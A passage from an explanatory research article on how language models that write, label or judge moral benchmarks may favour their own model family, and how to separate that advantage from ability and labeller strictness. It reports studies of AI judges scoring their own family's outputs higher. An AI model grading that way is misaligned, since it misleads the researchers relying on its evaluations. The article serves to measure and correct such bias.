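# Self-preference and same-family advantage when language models label moral benchmarks

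## How a language model comes to supply the answers to a moral benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models. In a moral benchmark, the items are short situations, and the score represents how well a model judges right and wrong, or which values it prioritizes when it has to choose. Many scoring rules compare the answers with reference labels. People supplied the labels for the ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020 and which researchers still use. Many newer benchmarks get their labels from a language model.

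One reason to use a language model is the number of labels needed. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) used a single open-weight model from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-120B, to produce 25,352 annotations of moral reasoning, and human annotators then checked whether the annotations tracked real differences. However, models from the same family as the labelling model are often tested on the same benchmark.

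### One scenario, from first draft to score

You are a guest at a friend's house. Your friend has put a lot of effort into a dish you dislike. Do you force yourself to eat it, or admit that you don't like it?

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) contains 1,360 everyday dilemmas of this sort, including the dinner. The dinner could be turned into the simplest kind of test item, although *DailyDilemmas* itself works differently, as described below. Someone writes the situation and attaches a label, such as "not wrong" for eating the dish and keeping quiet. Each candidate, meaning each model under test, reads the situation and returns "wrong" or "not wrong", and a script checks the reply against the label. Over a few hundred items, the share of replies that match the label is the match rate. Papers usually call it accuracy, which assumes the label is right.

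*Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses the commonsense part of ETHICS in this way. The model classifies an action as wrong or not wrong, and the paper reports its accuracy on the scenarios where it gave a definite answer. The paper treats higher accuracy as stronger ethical alignment, which is justified only to the extent that the labels can be trusted.

A raw match rate flatters candidates when one answer is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write *p*ₒ for the observed match rate and *p*ₑ for the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each side uses each answer. Then

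κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose the labeller calls 70 of 100 items wrong, the candidate calls 80 wrong, and they agree on 80 items (65 as "wrong" and 15 as "not wrong"). The match rate is 0.80. But a candidate that assigned its 80 "wrong" answers at random would match on about 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 of the items. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.18 / 0.38, or about 0.47. A candidate that answered "wrong" every time would match on 70 items and get a kappa of zero.

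When the answers form a scale, researchers use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and can therefore be higher than the match rate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, had a language model place 229 acts on a five-step scale from extreme wrong to extreme virtue. Its label matched the median of three human annotators on 207 acts (90.4%) and was within one step of it on all but one of the 229. Weighted kappa was 0.969. That is about as good as model-made moral labels get, but the humans also agreed closely with one another, so the acts were not contentious.

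### Writer, labeller, judge

A model can do three easily confused jobs in a benchmark. The scenario writer produces or rewords the situation. The labeller supplies the reference answer before any candidate has seen the item. When candidates write free text rather than a one-word answer that can be compared with the reference, the judge reads and grades each response.

The dinner scenario could have different models as its writer, labeller and judge. The writer influences which situations appear and how sympathetic the friend sounds, but the labeller determines the right answer. The judge can respond to things the labeller is never given, such as a candidate's phrasing.

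*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios, keeps writing scenarios, setting criteria and grading responses unusually separate. Some of its scenarios come from earlier model-written sets, including DailyDilemmas. The criteria come from 53 people with training in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 of them to specify what good reasoning about each case should contain or avoid. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, then decides whether a response meets each criterion, and OpenAI's GPT-5 is among the models being tested. *MoReBench* takes the risk of favouritism into account when comparing possible judges with human graders. It computes agreement separately for responses by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, and separately again for two types of scenario, then scores each judge by its worst result, so a judge that is accurate on average but lenient towards one model scores badly.

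Some benchmarks use one model in two roles. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), GPT-4o reworded Reddit posts into dilemmas and also judged the advice that other models gave about them. The researchers chose it because it was not one of the 17 models under study, citing concern about "narcissism" in model evaluation. This choice prevents a model from grading itself, but doesn't by itself prevent it from grading other models from its family. *Right vs. Right* (2024) addressed concern about the model writing the dilemmas by having GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet each write the same number from the same prompts. *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took no such step. It used GPT-4o to expand 116 seed vignettes into 1,160 scenarios, then included GPT-4o among the models it tested.

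### Verdicts and grades

The "not wrong" attached to the dinner is a verdict, the simplest kind of label. A verdict can also be a score, and it can combine the judgments of several models. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models score the acceptability of 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, from 0 to 1, under five moral theories. Their algorithm estimates how reliable each model is and combines the scores into a single consensus probability, which can be converted to a yes or no by setting a threshold. They then measured how far each model departs from that consensus.

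Each model therefore helps produce the labels it is then scored against. Of the eight models in the study, four are Llamas and two are GPTs. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the result is "alignment with an emergent, model-based consensus" and not accuracy against ground truth. The fusion step also multiplies the models' likelihoods together, which assumes that their outputs are independent given the true label. If the four Llamas share a tendency, that assumption fails. They can then look reliable because they agree with each other, and shift the consensus toward their own answers.

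MoReBench grades written reasoning against a set of criteria, which serve as the label. Each criterion carries a weight, from +3 for a critically important point down to −3 for a critically damaging one, and the judge's yes-or-no decisions add up to a score. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) found that 44% of the human-written criteria broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those criteria to comply raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, with the same responses and the same judge. The paper also tested models at writing the criteria, a job philosophers had done for MoReBench. On a sample of 100 cases, criteria written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the human ones, so a benchmark builder could reasonably argue for replacing the philosophers with a model.

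### Value tags

DailyDilemmas labels each of the two actions in a dilemma with value tags, which are names of values such as honesty or care. It has no verdicts or grades. GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas and made all the tags.

Chiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a seed action from an older collection of social norms, "When you don't like a certain food, eating it", and GPT-4 turned it into the dinner scenario above. It then wrote two short stories of about 80 words, one for each way the evening could go badly. From the stories it listed the people affected (you, your friend, perhaps the other guests) and the values at stake for each of them. It tagged eating the dish with care, for the trouble your friend took, and declining it with honesty.

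Each candidate model then chooses an action in every dilemma. A model that chooses to eat the dish adds one to care's "selected" count and one to honesty's "neglected" count. The model's preference for a value is the difference between that value's two counts over 1,360 dilemmas, after normalising. Using this method, Chiu and colleagues reported that GPT-4-turbo favours truthfulness by 9.4%, while Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model of the time, neglects it by 9.7%.

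The tags determine what each choice counts as, even though the candidates never see them. There is no correct choice about the dish, and no match rate is calculated. If another labeller had tagged declining with self-respect and eating with gratitude, every candidate would choose exactly as before, but their choices at that dinner would no longer count as evidence about honesty. Replacing the tags across the whole set could change the published profiles even if every candidate's choices stayed the same.

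To check GPT-4's tags, Chiu and colleagues compared the values for five closely matching Reddit posts with the top comments on those posts, and found about 60% of the values reflected there. This is some evidence that GPT-4 was not inventing values, but five posts is a very small sample. They also say that the spread of values in the set reveals GPT-4's bias, with more than half of the tags that map onto Aristotle's virtues falling under truthfulness. They relied on one labeller because other models they tried at the start, such as Llama-2-70B, could not follow the instructions. That constraint is long gone, but the practice of having a single model make the tags continues. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), GPT-4o names the value behind each option in dilemmas that real people posted online, and two of the authors checked 800 of its tags.

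*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method with a different labeller to build AIRiskDilemmas, a benchmark of hard choices faced by AI systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, expanded each of 1,040 simple yes-or-no questions about risky AI behaviour into ten detailed dilemmas, of which 3,000 were kept. Claude then tagged every action with values, sorted the tags into 16 classes such as Privacy, Care and Truthfulness, and flagged the actions that involved deception, power-seeking and other risky behaviours. Claude models were also among the more than 20 models tested.

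Each value gets an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. If a candidate reports a colleague's falsified data when staying silent would have protected sick patients, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. After enough such contests, the ratings give the candidate's order of priorities. Privacy came first or second for all the flagship models, while Care ranged from the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 to tenth and eleventh for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

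Chiu and colleagues had two human annotators rate how strongly each tagged value supported its action in 150 dilemmas. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5, with a weighted kappa of 0.61 between the annotators. The tags passed this check, but the annotators rated only the values they were shown. Chiu and colleagues did not ask them which values they would have named themselves, and a dilemma can easily have four or five defensible ones.

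The choice of labeller might have affected two of the findings. First, actions tagged with truthfulness carry 0.22 times the risk of power-seeking that other actions do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied both the value tag and the risk flag, so part of that link may come from how one model associates the two ideas. This can't explain the whole link, because across 28 models a higher rating for truthfulness also went with safer behaviour on HarmBench, a separate test. The second finding concerns consistency. When researchers asked the models which values they preferred, GPT-4o gave steadier answers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.629 against 0.550 on a measure of agreement). When they inferred the values from the models' choices, using Claude's tags, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was steadier (0.762 against 0.692). One would expect a reversal like this if a Claude candidate reads dilemmas the way a Claude labeller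 does, but also sometimes by chance, with two models and two different ways of measuring steadiness. Distinguishing these explanations would require a label swap, in which a GPT model redoes the tags and researchers recompute everything using the same dilemmas and choices.

### Relatives, and the missing answer key

A model family is roughly a developer's line of related models, such as the GPTs, the Claudes or the Qwens. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a family more exactly, as models that share an architectural blueprint and have substantially overlapping training data. Its experiments use this definition on general chat tasks, not moral items. The paper distinguishes family membership from two closer relationships, being the same model and inheritance. In inheritance, developers fine-tune one model from another or train it on the other's outputs. This can link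 models from different companies. For example, a small open model trained on GPT-4o's answers is in one sense a relative of GPT-4o.

If two Claude models agree that 17 × 24 is 408, anyone can check the answer by multiplying, and a shared mistake would show up. No calculation can check the answer in the dinner example. MoReBench notes that moral dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions, while maths and code problems often have one correct answer. So when a labeller and its sibling both choose honesty, their answers may reflect something true about friendship, or a habit both models picked up in training. The match rate is the same in either case. Kappa can't distinguish the two either, because a shared habit also produces agreement beyond chance.

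Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4, alongside an automatic measure of text similarity, to count the considerations that each model's criteria for moral items included and the human criteria lacked. Of the 11 models compared, GPT-5.4 had the best ratio of extra considerations to missing ones, at 4.44 to 1, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.88 to 1. GPT-5.4 may write the richest criteria, or it may be the model most likely to count its own points as distinct. The study's design can't separate these two explanations.

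Human labels for the same items are a natural and useful comparison, but they are not moral truth, and a model can match them while giving different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) collected labels and reasons from people and models on 500 items derived from ETHICS. The models often matched the human majority on the label. Their reasons differed systematically from people's, even when the labels matched, with a different balance among harm, respect, promise-keeping and desert.

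There is some reason to suspect that labellers favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges tend to give higher scores to completions from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges do not. But those judges grade written text, whereas a labeller that assigns answers such as "wrong" or "honesty" in advance never sees a candidate's prose and has no style to recognise. Any advantage it gives models from its own family has to come through its moral judgements. The question is therefore whether the choice of labeller favours models from the labeller's family after controlling for each candidate's general ability and the labeller's general severity.

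## Measuring a family advantage apart from ability and strictness

If a model labels a set of moral scenarios and researchers then test it on them with the same prompt, it will score close to 100% because it is answering the same questions again. This score measures how consistently the model repeats its answers, and it would be just as high for a model with no self-preference.

Models usually, but not always, give the same verdict when a moral question is repeated. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times each. Depending on the model and its reasoning setting, the yes-or-no verdict varied between repeats on 0 to 7 of the scenarios. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used four older models and 2,939 dilemmas from a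 Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. With five verdicts to choose from, GPT-4.1 gave the same one all three times on 96.1% of the dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%. Pairs of different models agreed on only 63.4% to 77.3%. So if DeepSeek's first run were the answer key, its second run would score about 87% or more, and none of the other three models would score above about 77%. This ten-point gap follows from the agreement rates alone. Researchers can widen it by setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, to zero. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the result as near-perfect test-retest consistency.

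A model's agreement with its own labels depends heavily on keeping the prompt the same. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of the verdicts on unaltered dilemmas changed. A model scored against its own labels under a reordered prompt would therefore match about 77% of them, no more than the closest pair of different models match each other.

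A sibling, meaning a different model from the labeller's family, is the useful candidate for measuring a family advantage because its answers don't simply repeat the labels, as the labeller's own would. But a sibling can score highly without a family advantage. It may match every labeller's labels well, or this labeller's labels may be easy for any model to match.

### Splitting a score into parts

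Write P(g,c) for the score of candidate c against the labels of labeller g. Then

P(g,c) = mean + strictness(g) + ability(c) + interaction(g,c).

The mean is the average score across the whole table of labellers and candidates. Strictness(g) is how much labeller g raises or lowers every candidate's score, so it is negative for a strict labeller. Ability(c) is how much better candidate c does than the average candidate, across all labellers. The interaction is the remainder, which is specific to each pair of labeller and candidate. To make the split unique, the strictness terms must sum to zero, the ability terms must sum to zero, and the interactions must sum to zero in each row and each column.

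With fixed moral labels, the terms "strictness" and "ability" can mislead, because neither measures moral quality. A labeller is strict if candidates find its labels hard to match, perhaps because its verdicts are unusual or noisy. A candidate is able if it matches most labellers, so a model with thoroughly conventional views would count as very able.

The same-family advantage is how much higher the interaction is for same-family pairs than for unrelated pairs. If only general ability and strictness affected the scores, every interaction would be zero, and so would the advantage, however well a sibling model scored.

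### Along the row or down the column

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied this model to judges that compare written answers. The prompts came from general chat benchmarks, not moral ones. The study used four families of open-weight models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from every family compared all six pairings of the families' answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own output, so every same-family case involves an answer from a different model in the judge's family.

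A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the scores from the two orders are averaged. P(g,c) is the average support that judge g gives candidate c over 582 comparisons.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other candidates is a natural way to look for favouritism, but this row contrast mostly measured how good each family's answers were. Across the four families, it had a correlation of 0.95 with candidate ability, as estimated from wins and losses. The Qwen judge supported Qwen 16 points more than it supported the other candidates, while the Yi judge supported Yi very slightly less than the others. This makes Qwen look badly biased and Yi fair, but according to the judges as a whole, Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest.

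Awuni and colleagues therefore compare down the column, holding the candidate fixed and testing whether it gets more support from its own family's judge than from the other three. The candidate's ability is the same on both sides, so it cancels out.

| Candidate family | Support from own family's judge | Mean support from the other judges | Row contrast | Column contrast (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
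| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.06 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.16 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.00 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.06 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) |

All four families now show a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 points, and Yi's is as large as Qwen's. The average lift is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

In 55.4% of pairs, the judge picked a different winner when the order changed. Each such pair scores 0.5 and adds nothing to the lift, so the procedure probably hides some favouritism. The average lift among the consistent pairs alone was 21.1 points, but this is not a corrected estimate, because that subset over-represents steady judges such as Qwen. On the other hand, the comparison is between Yi's judge and three judges that each favour a rival of Yi's, so the lift would be smaller against a neutral judge.

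The direction of the result is more robust than its size. Awuni and colleagues tried 72 combinations of tie rule, prompt source and judge size, and the average lift was positive in all of them, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge reduced the main figure from 6.7 to 3.7. Much of the effect is also associated with how predictable the text is to the judge, which cannot influence a labeller that never reads the candidates' prose.

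### Why match rates need both corrections

The column contrast works in that study because each comparison splits one unit of support between two answers. Every judge therefore gives an average support of 0.5, so no judge can score all answers low, and the strictness term is zero for all four judges.

A match rate need not be 0.5. If a labeller has unusual views about promises, every candidate will match it less often, including those from its own family. A column contrast on match rates compares one labeller with others, so differences in strictness affect it, just as differences in ability affect the row contrast.

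Here is an invented example with three families. Each entry is the share of labels matched, and the labeller and candidate in each family are different models.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Labeller B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Labeller C | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The table was built with an advantage of 0.06 for every family. Without it, the diagonal would read 0.84, 0.76 and 0.74.

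Along the rows, family A's contrast is 0.90 minus the average of 0.80 and 0.76, which is 0.12. Family B's is 0.06, and family C's is 0. Down the columns, family A's contrast is 0.90 minus the average of 0.80 and 0.82, which is 0.09. Family B's is 0.03, and family C's is 0.06. Family C appears to have no advantage in the row contrast because candidate C is weak. Family B's advantage is half as large in the column contrast as in the row contrast because labeller B is strict.

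In symbols, with k families, the row contrast for family f is k/(k − 1) × [ability(f) + interaction(f,f)]. The column contrast is the same expression with strictness(f) in place of ability(f). To isolate the interaction, subtract both the row mean and the column mean from each cell, then add back the overall mean, which the first two steps have removed twice. Statisticians call this double-centring. The row means here are 0.82, 0.78 and 0.80, the column means are 0.84, 0.80 and 0.76, and the overall mean is 0.80. For family A,

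0.90 − 0.82 − 0.84 + 0.80 = 0.04.

The other two diagonal cells are also 0.04, and every off-diagonal cell is −0.02. The diagonal value is less than 0.06 because the advantage raised the subtracted means. Multiplying it by k/(k − 1), which is 3/2 here, recovers 0.06.

The three row contrasts average 0.06, and so do the three column contrasts. In a complete table with one labeller and one candidate per family, the main effects cancel out in the average. So either contrast may be fine for a paper that reports only an overall advantage from such a table, but either can mislead about which family benefits most.

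*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference on a different task, translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote a translation test and graded all three models on it. Self-preference was a model's rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two, which is a column contrast on ranks. Over four translation directions, it averaged −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT and −0.55 for Claude, where a more negative number means more self-preference.

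Ranks remove strictness only if they have the same total on every benchmark. The three models' average ranks should add up to 6 (first, second and third place), but they add up to between 4.1 and 4.5, depending on the benchmark. Apparently, tied models all received the better rank, so some benchmarks are still more generous than others. Double-centring the published averages gives self-preference estimates of −0.26 for Gemini, −0.40 for GPT and −0.44 for Claude. All three still show self-preference, but Claude's no longer looks nearly twice the size of GPT's.

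### Families with unequal advantages

When families have different advantages, double-centring attributes part of one family's advantage to the others. The invented table doesn't show this because every family in it has the same advantage. Suppose only family A had an advantage, of 0.12. The procedure would then report 0.08 for A and 0.02 for each of the others. The average is right, but A's advantage has affected the means used to estimate B's and C's. With three families, each estimate is half the family's own advantage and half the average of all three. Adding families reduces this mixing. With ten, the family's own advantage makes up eight ninths of the weight.

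A family advantage can be measured by predicting each diagonal cell, where labeller and candidate are from the same family, using only unrelated pairs, so that the advantage can't inflate the prediction. Under labeller C's labels, candidate A scores 0.82 and candidate B scores 0.78, a difference of 0.04. Labeller A gives candidate B 0.80, so if family made no difference, it should give candidate A about 0.84. It gives 0.90, so the advantage is 0.06.

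Separating a family advantage from ability and strictness requires at least three model families. With only two, such as GPT and Claude, no unrelated labeller can show how the two candidates compare. The table then shows only the sum of the two advantages, so a large advantage for GPT and none for Claude looks the same as a moderate advantage for each.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) likewise measure how much a judge favours its own output by comparing it only with output from other model families. If the comparison included other models from the judge's family, a judge that favoured its whole family would appear to favour its own output less.

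### The regression form

Real benchmarks are rarely this tidy. They may have five GPT candidates, two Claudes and one labeller that failed on some items. A regression handles the uneven numbers:

match(i,g,c) = mean + strictness(g) + ability(c) + φ × family(g,c) + error,

where match(i,g,c) is 1 if candidate c gives labeller g's answer on item i and 0 otherwise. There is one strictness term for each labeller and one ability term for each candidate, which statisticians call fixed effects. The variable family(g,c) is 1 when the two models are relatives and 0 when they are not, so φ is the same-family advantage. In the invented table, φ comes out at 0.06. Replacing φ with a separate coefficient for each family avoids the leak described above.

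If some candidates are the same models as the labellers, those pairs need a separate term or should be dropped. Otherwise a model's consistency with itself will be counted as family advantage. *Play Favorites* has separate self and family terms for this reason. To account for ability, its regression includes the score that human annotators gave to the same completion, instead of a fixed effect for each candidate. It therefore measures whether a judge scores models from its own family higher than the human score would predict. As a check, its researchers replaced the human scores with the average from models outside the family in question, and found similar self- and family-preference. A moral benchmark without human labels could use the same kind of average.

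Awuni and colleagues also ran a regression on the log-odds scale, which behaves better than raw percentages when scores are near 0 or 100. The same-family coefficient was 0.270 without controls and 0.301 with controls for ability, answer length, similarity of style and several fixed effects. On a subset of items where two human annotators had agreed on the better answer, adding their verdict as a control raised the coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. These controls should have shrunk the coefficient if judges favoured their own family's answers only because those answers were better. However, the annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48), so they may have missed some differences in quality.

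### How many items it takes

Resampling the items gives an interval around φ. Each resample draws as many items as the benchmark has, with replacement, and keeps every label and answer for a drawn item together. The interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the φ values from a thousand or more resamples.

Items are the right unit to resample because the entries in the table are not independent. If labeller A gives a strange verdict on the dinner with the disliked dish, that verdict lowers the match rate of every candidate in A's row. Awuni and colleagues resampled whole prompts, and Madur resampled whole scenarios. For their main measure, Pombal and colleagues pooled and resampled individual verdicts. Several of those verdicts can concern the same answer, so their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

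With yes-or-no verdicts, most items have no effect on the result, which depends only on items that divide both the labellers and the candidates. Take labellers A and C and candidates A and B, as in the prediction above. If the labellers agree on an item, replacing one with the other changes neither candidate's score. If the candidates agree, the replacement changes both scores by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same.

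Suppose 100 items out of 1,000 are like this, and candidate A agrees with its relative on 65 of them and with labeller C on 35. Each item counts twice because candidate A gains on candidate B under one labeller and falls behind it under the other. The advantage is 2 × (65 − 35) / 1,000 = 0.06, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.10. In a benchmark of 100 items with the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.18.

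Moral benchmarks of that size exist, and frontier models agree on most of their items. In Madur's set of 100 scenarios, the five models were unanimous on 79 when answering without extended reasoning, and two models disagreed on about ten on average. At most that many items can divide both a given pair of labellers and a given pair of candidates, and probably fewer do. A null result on such a benchmark would provide almost no evidence about whether a family advantage of six points exists.

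### When ability does not add up

In the additive model, a candidate's ability adds the same number of points under every labeller. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows both how useful the model is and how this assumption can fail.

One experiment aimed to measure self-preference without any prose for a judge to recognise. Ten recent models each repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then rated the resulting sets on seven-point scales without knowing which model had chosen them. This resembles moral labelling more than an essay contest does, though the task has no moral content. In the raw averages, several models seemed to favour their own sets. GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points above the others, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 below. Kimi K2.6 rated its own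 1.09 above, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's sets among the best.

Chae and colleagues fitted a regression with terms for the judge, for the model that made the selection, and for self-preference. The estimated self-preference was 0.18 points, which was statistically significant. They then left out two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. The estimate fell to 0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

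A judge that gives nearly everything a 5 or a 6 will overrate weak work and underrate strong work, whoever produced it. If its own work is weak, the additive model predicts a lower score than the judge gives, and the difference shows up as self-preference. This may be why the two indifferent judges here appear to favour their own work.

A noisy labeller has the same effect on match rates. In a hypothetical example, labellers A and B give identical labels, which candidates A, B and C match on 90%, 80% and 70% of items. Labeller C gives the same labels with a random quarter of them flipped, so the candidates match it on 70%, 65% and 60%, and the gaps between them are halved. No family has an advantage in this example, but double-centring gives family C an advantage of five points. If candidate C were the strongest of the three, family C would show a disadvantage.

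A builder should check each labeller's repeat consistency before estimating anything, and can reduce noise by taking the majority label from several runs. Leaving out a labeller that barely separates the candidates, as Chae and colleagues did, is defensible if the exclusion rule is fixed in advance. The regression in *Play Favorites* is a less drastic option. It gives each judge its own slope, so the same difference in quality can affect one judge's scores less than another's.

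### Extra agreement may be correct

If the method worked perfectly and found an advantage of six points, it would show that models from the labeller's family agree with it more often than their general ability and the labeller's strictness would predict, but not that the labels they agree on are wrong.

For some of their tasks, Pombal and colleagues could check the answers with a program, so they counted how often a judge passed work that had failed a requirement such as "no commas". They then divided the rate for the judge's relatives by the rate for unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means that the judge wrongly passes its relatives' work more often. Moral items cannot be checked this way, so the interaction has the same limit as the match rate and kappa. It is equally positive whether the siblings share a habit or an insight.

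Human labels help answer a narrower question, which is whether the siblings' extra agreement moves them away from human judgments. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a measure of this kind for maths and language tasks. It divides a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same labels, which adjusts for how hard the labels are to match. It then subtracts the same ratio computed with human labels, which adjusts for ability. The method requires the human benchmark to be equally new to every model, but some models had apparently seen its test items in training. This inflated their scores on it and made every model-written benchmark appear unfair to them. Public moral datasets that have been online since 2020 carry the same risk.

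Even in a clean comparison, a family advantage measured against human labels concerns agreement with people. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning, distinguishes whether a model reflects human values, which this comparison addresses, from whether it identifies and correctly applies moral principles.

The method also cannot detect a bias that all the families share. If every labeller and every candidate is too lenient about white lies, because they all learned from similar text or from one another's output, the mean of the table rises but the interactions stay at zero.

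## Choosing which swap of the label generator to run

A benchmark with one labeller gives a single row of scores, which is not enough to separate a family advantage from ability. To learn more, a researcher has to change the labeller, the scenario writer or the list of candidates, and score again. Some of these changes take almost no work, while others need human annotators or thousands of new scenarios, so it helps to estimate first how much new labels could change the results.

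### The most that a new labeller can change

Suppose labellers G and H disagree on a share D of items with two options, such as "wrong" and "not wrong". Only the disputed items can change a candidate's score, and on each of those it must match exactly one labeller. A candidate that sides with G on a share p of the disputed items gains Dp from them under G's labels and D(1 − p) under H's. Its score under G minus its score under H is therefore

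Dp − D(1 − p) = D(2p − 1).

This can never exceed D in either direction, however biased the labellers are. If two candidates side with G on shares p₁ and p₂, the gap between them changes by

D(2p₁ − 1) − D(2p₂ − 1) = 2D(p₁ − p₂).

If D = 0.09, p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.4, the first candidate scores 3.6 points higher under G than under H, the second scores 1.8 points lower, and the gap between them changes by 5.4 points. If the first candidate is G's sibling and H is unrelated to both candidates, the additive model attributes all 5.4 points to G's family. If H is instead the second candidate's sibling, the 5.4 points are the sum of two family advantages.

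With three or more options, a candidate can also match neither labeller. If it matches G on a share p of the disputed items and H on a share q, its score changes by D(p − q), which is still at most D. This bound applies to match rates but not to kappa, because kappa's correction for chance also changes with the labeller.

Finding D requires one extra labelling run but no new answers from the candidates. If D is 0.02, the gap between two candidates can't change by more than four points, so that swap can't reverse a five-point lead.

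### Five swaps, from cheapest to most expensive

| Swap | What stays fixed | What it can show | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sibling replaces the labeller in the list of candidates | Items and labels | How much of the labeller's own score came from repeating itself | The sibling's ability and any family advantage |
| Another family's model labels the same items | Items and candidates' answers | Whether the gaps between candidates depend on the labeller | Both families' advantages, if each has a candidate |
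| Another model writes the scenarios | Labelling rule and candidates | Whether the writer's relatives do better on its scenarios | The writer's influence and the difficulty of the new scenarios, unless several families answer |
| People label the same items | Items and candidates' answers | Whether siblings' extra agreement is also agreement with people | Models' errors and annotators' errors |
| Every labeller scores every candidate | Items and candidates' answers | Each family's advantage, apart from ability and strictness | Biases that all the families share |

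Testing a sibling instead of the labeller takes one model run. It matters because a model's score on its own material can differ greatly from its score on other material. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), a benchmark of indirect and playful Chinese online comments, reports that GPT 5.5 answered 97.34% of its own questions correctly but only 62.95% of those that other models wrote. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 89.82% and 59.70%. Self-repetition doesn't fully explain these gaps, since other models also found Claude's questions comparatively easy. Kimi K2.6 got only 31.82% on its own questions. The benchmark's main score sensibly leaves out each model's own questions, but it would still include questions that a sibling wrote.

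Replacing the labeller with a model from another family is usually the most useful swap for the effort, because researchers can rescore the stored answers without running the candidates again. The best replacement comes from a family with no candidates in the test, so that same-family preference can't favour any of them. *ReFigBench* (2026) made this kind of swap with a judge on a non-moral task, rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides. Qwen3.6-27B, which was from a different family than the models in all ten agent configurations, regraded 10,000 outputs that GPT-5.4 had graded. Every configuration's average rose by 6 to 14 points, but the rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.988). If the judges had differed only in strictness, all ten averages would have risen by the same amount. The eight-point spread could come from a judge that uses a narrower range of scores,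 or from a family effect too small to reorder the agents.

Replacing one label generator with another from the same family cannot reveal a family advantage. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini wrote scenarios that set two values against each other, and GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini then checked the scenarios and labelled the values on each side. Using three validators can catch one model's errors. But if GPT-5's labels replaced GPT-4o's, the labeller would still be from the same family as every GPT candidate and no Claude candidate. The family term in the additive model is the same before and after the swap, so it cancels. Close agreement between the two sets of labels would not rule out a family advantage, because a habit shared by all GPT models would also produce that agreement.

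A cross-family swap is easier to interpret with a control, in which researchers replace one labeller unrelated to the candidate with another unrelated one and measure how far the candidate's score moves. If the score falls when a labeller from the candidate's own family is replaced, that is little evidence of same-family advantage unless the fall is larger than the movement in the control.

Labels can also come from a pool of models. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to 50 Khmer school questions by their overlap with 18,274 reference answers from nine model families, without a judge. A model's own references raised its score, so the leaderboard excludes them but keeps references from other models in the same family. Rankings under different sets of references correlated at 0.95 or higher.

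### Changing the scenario writer

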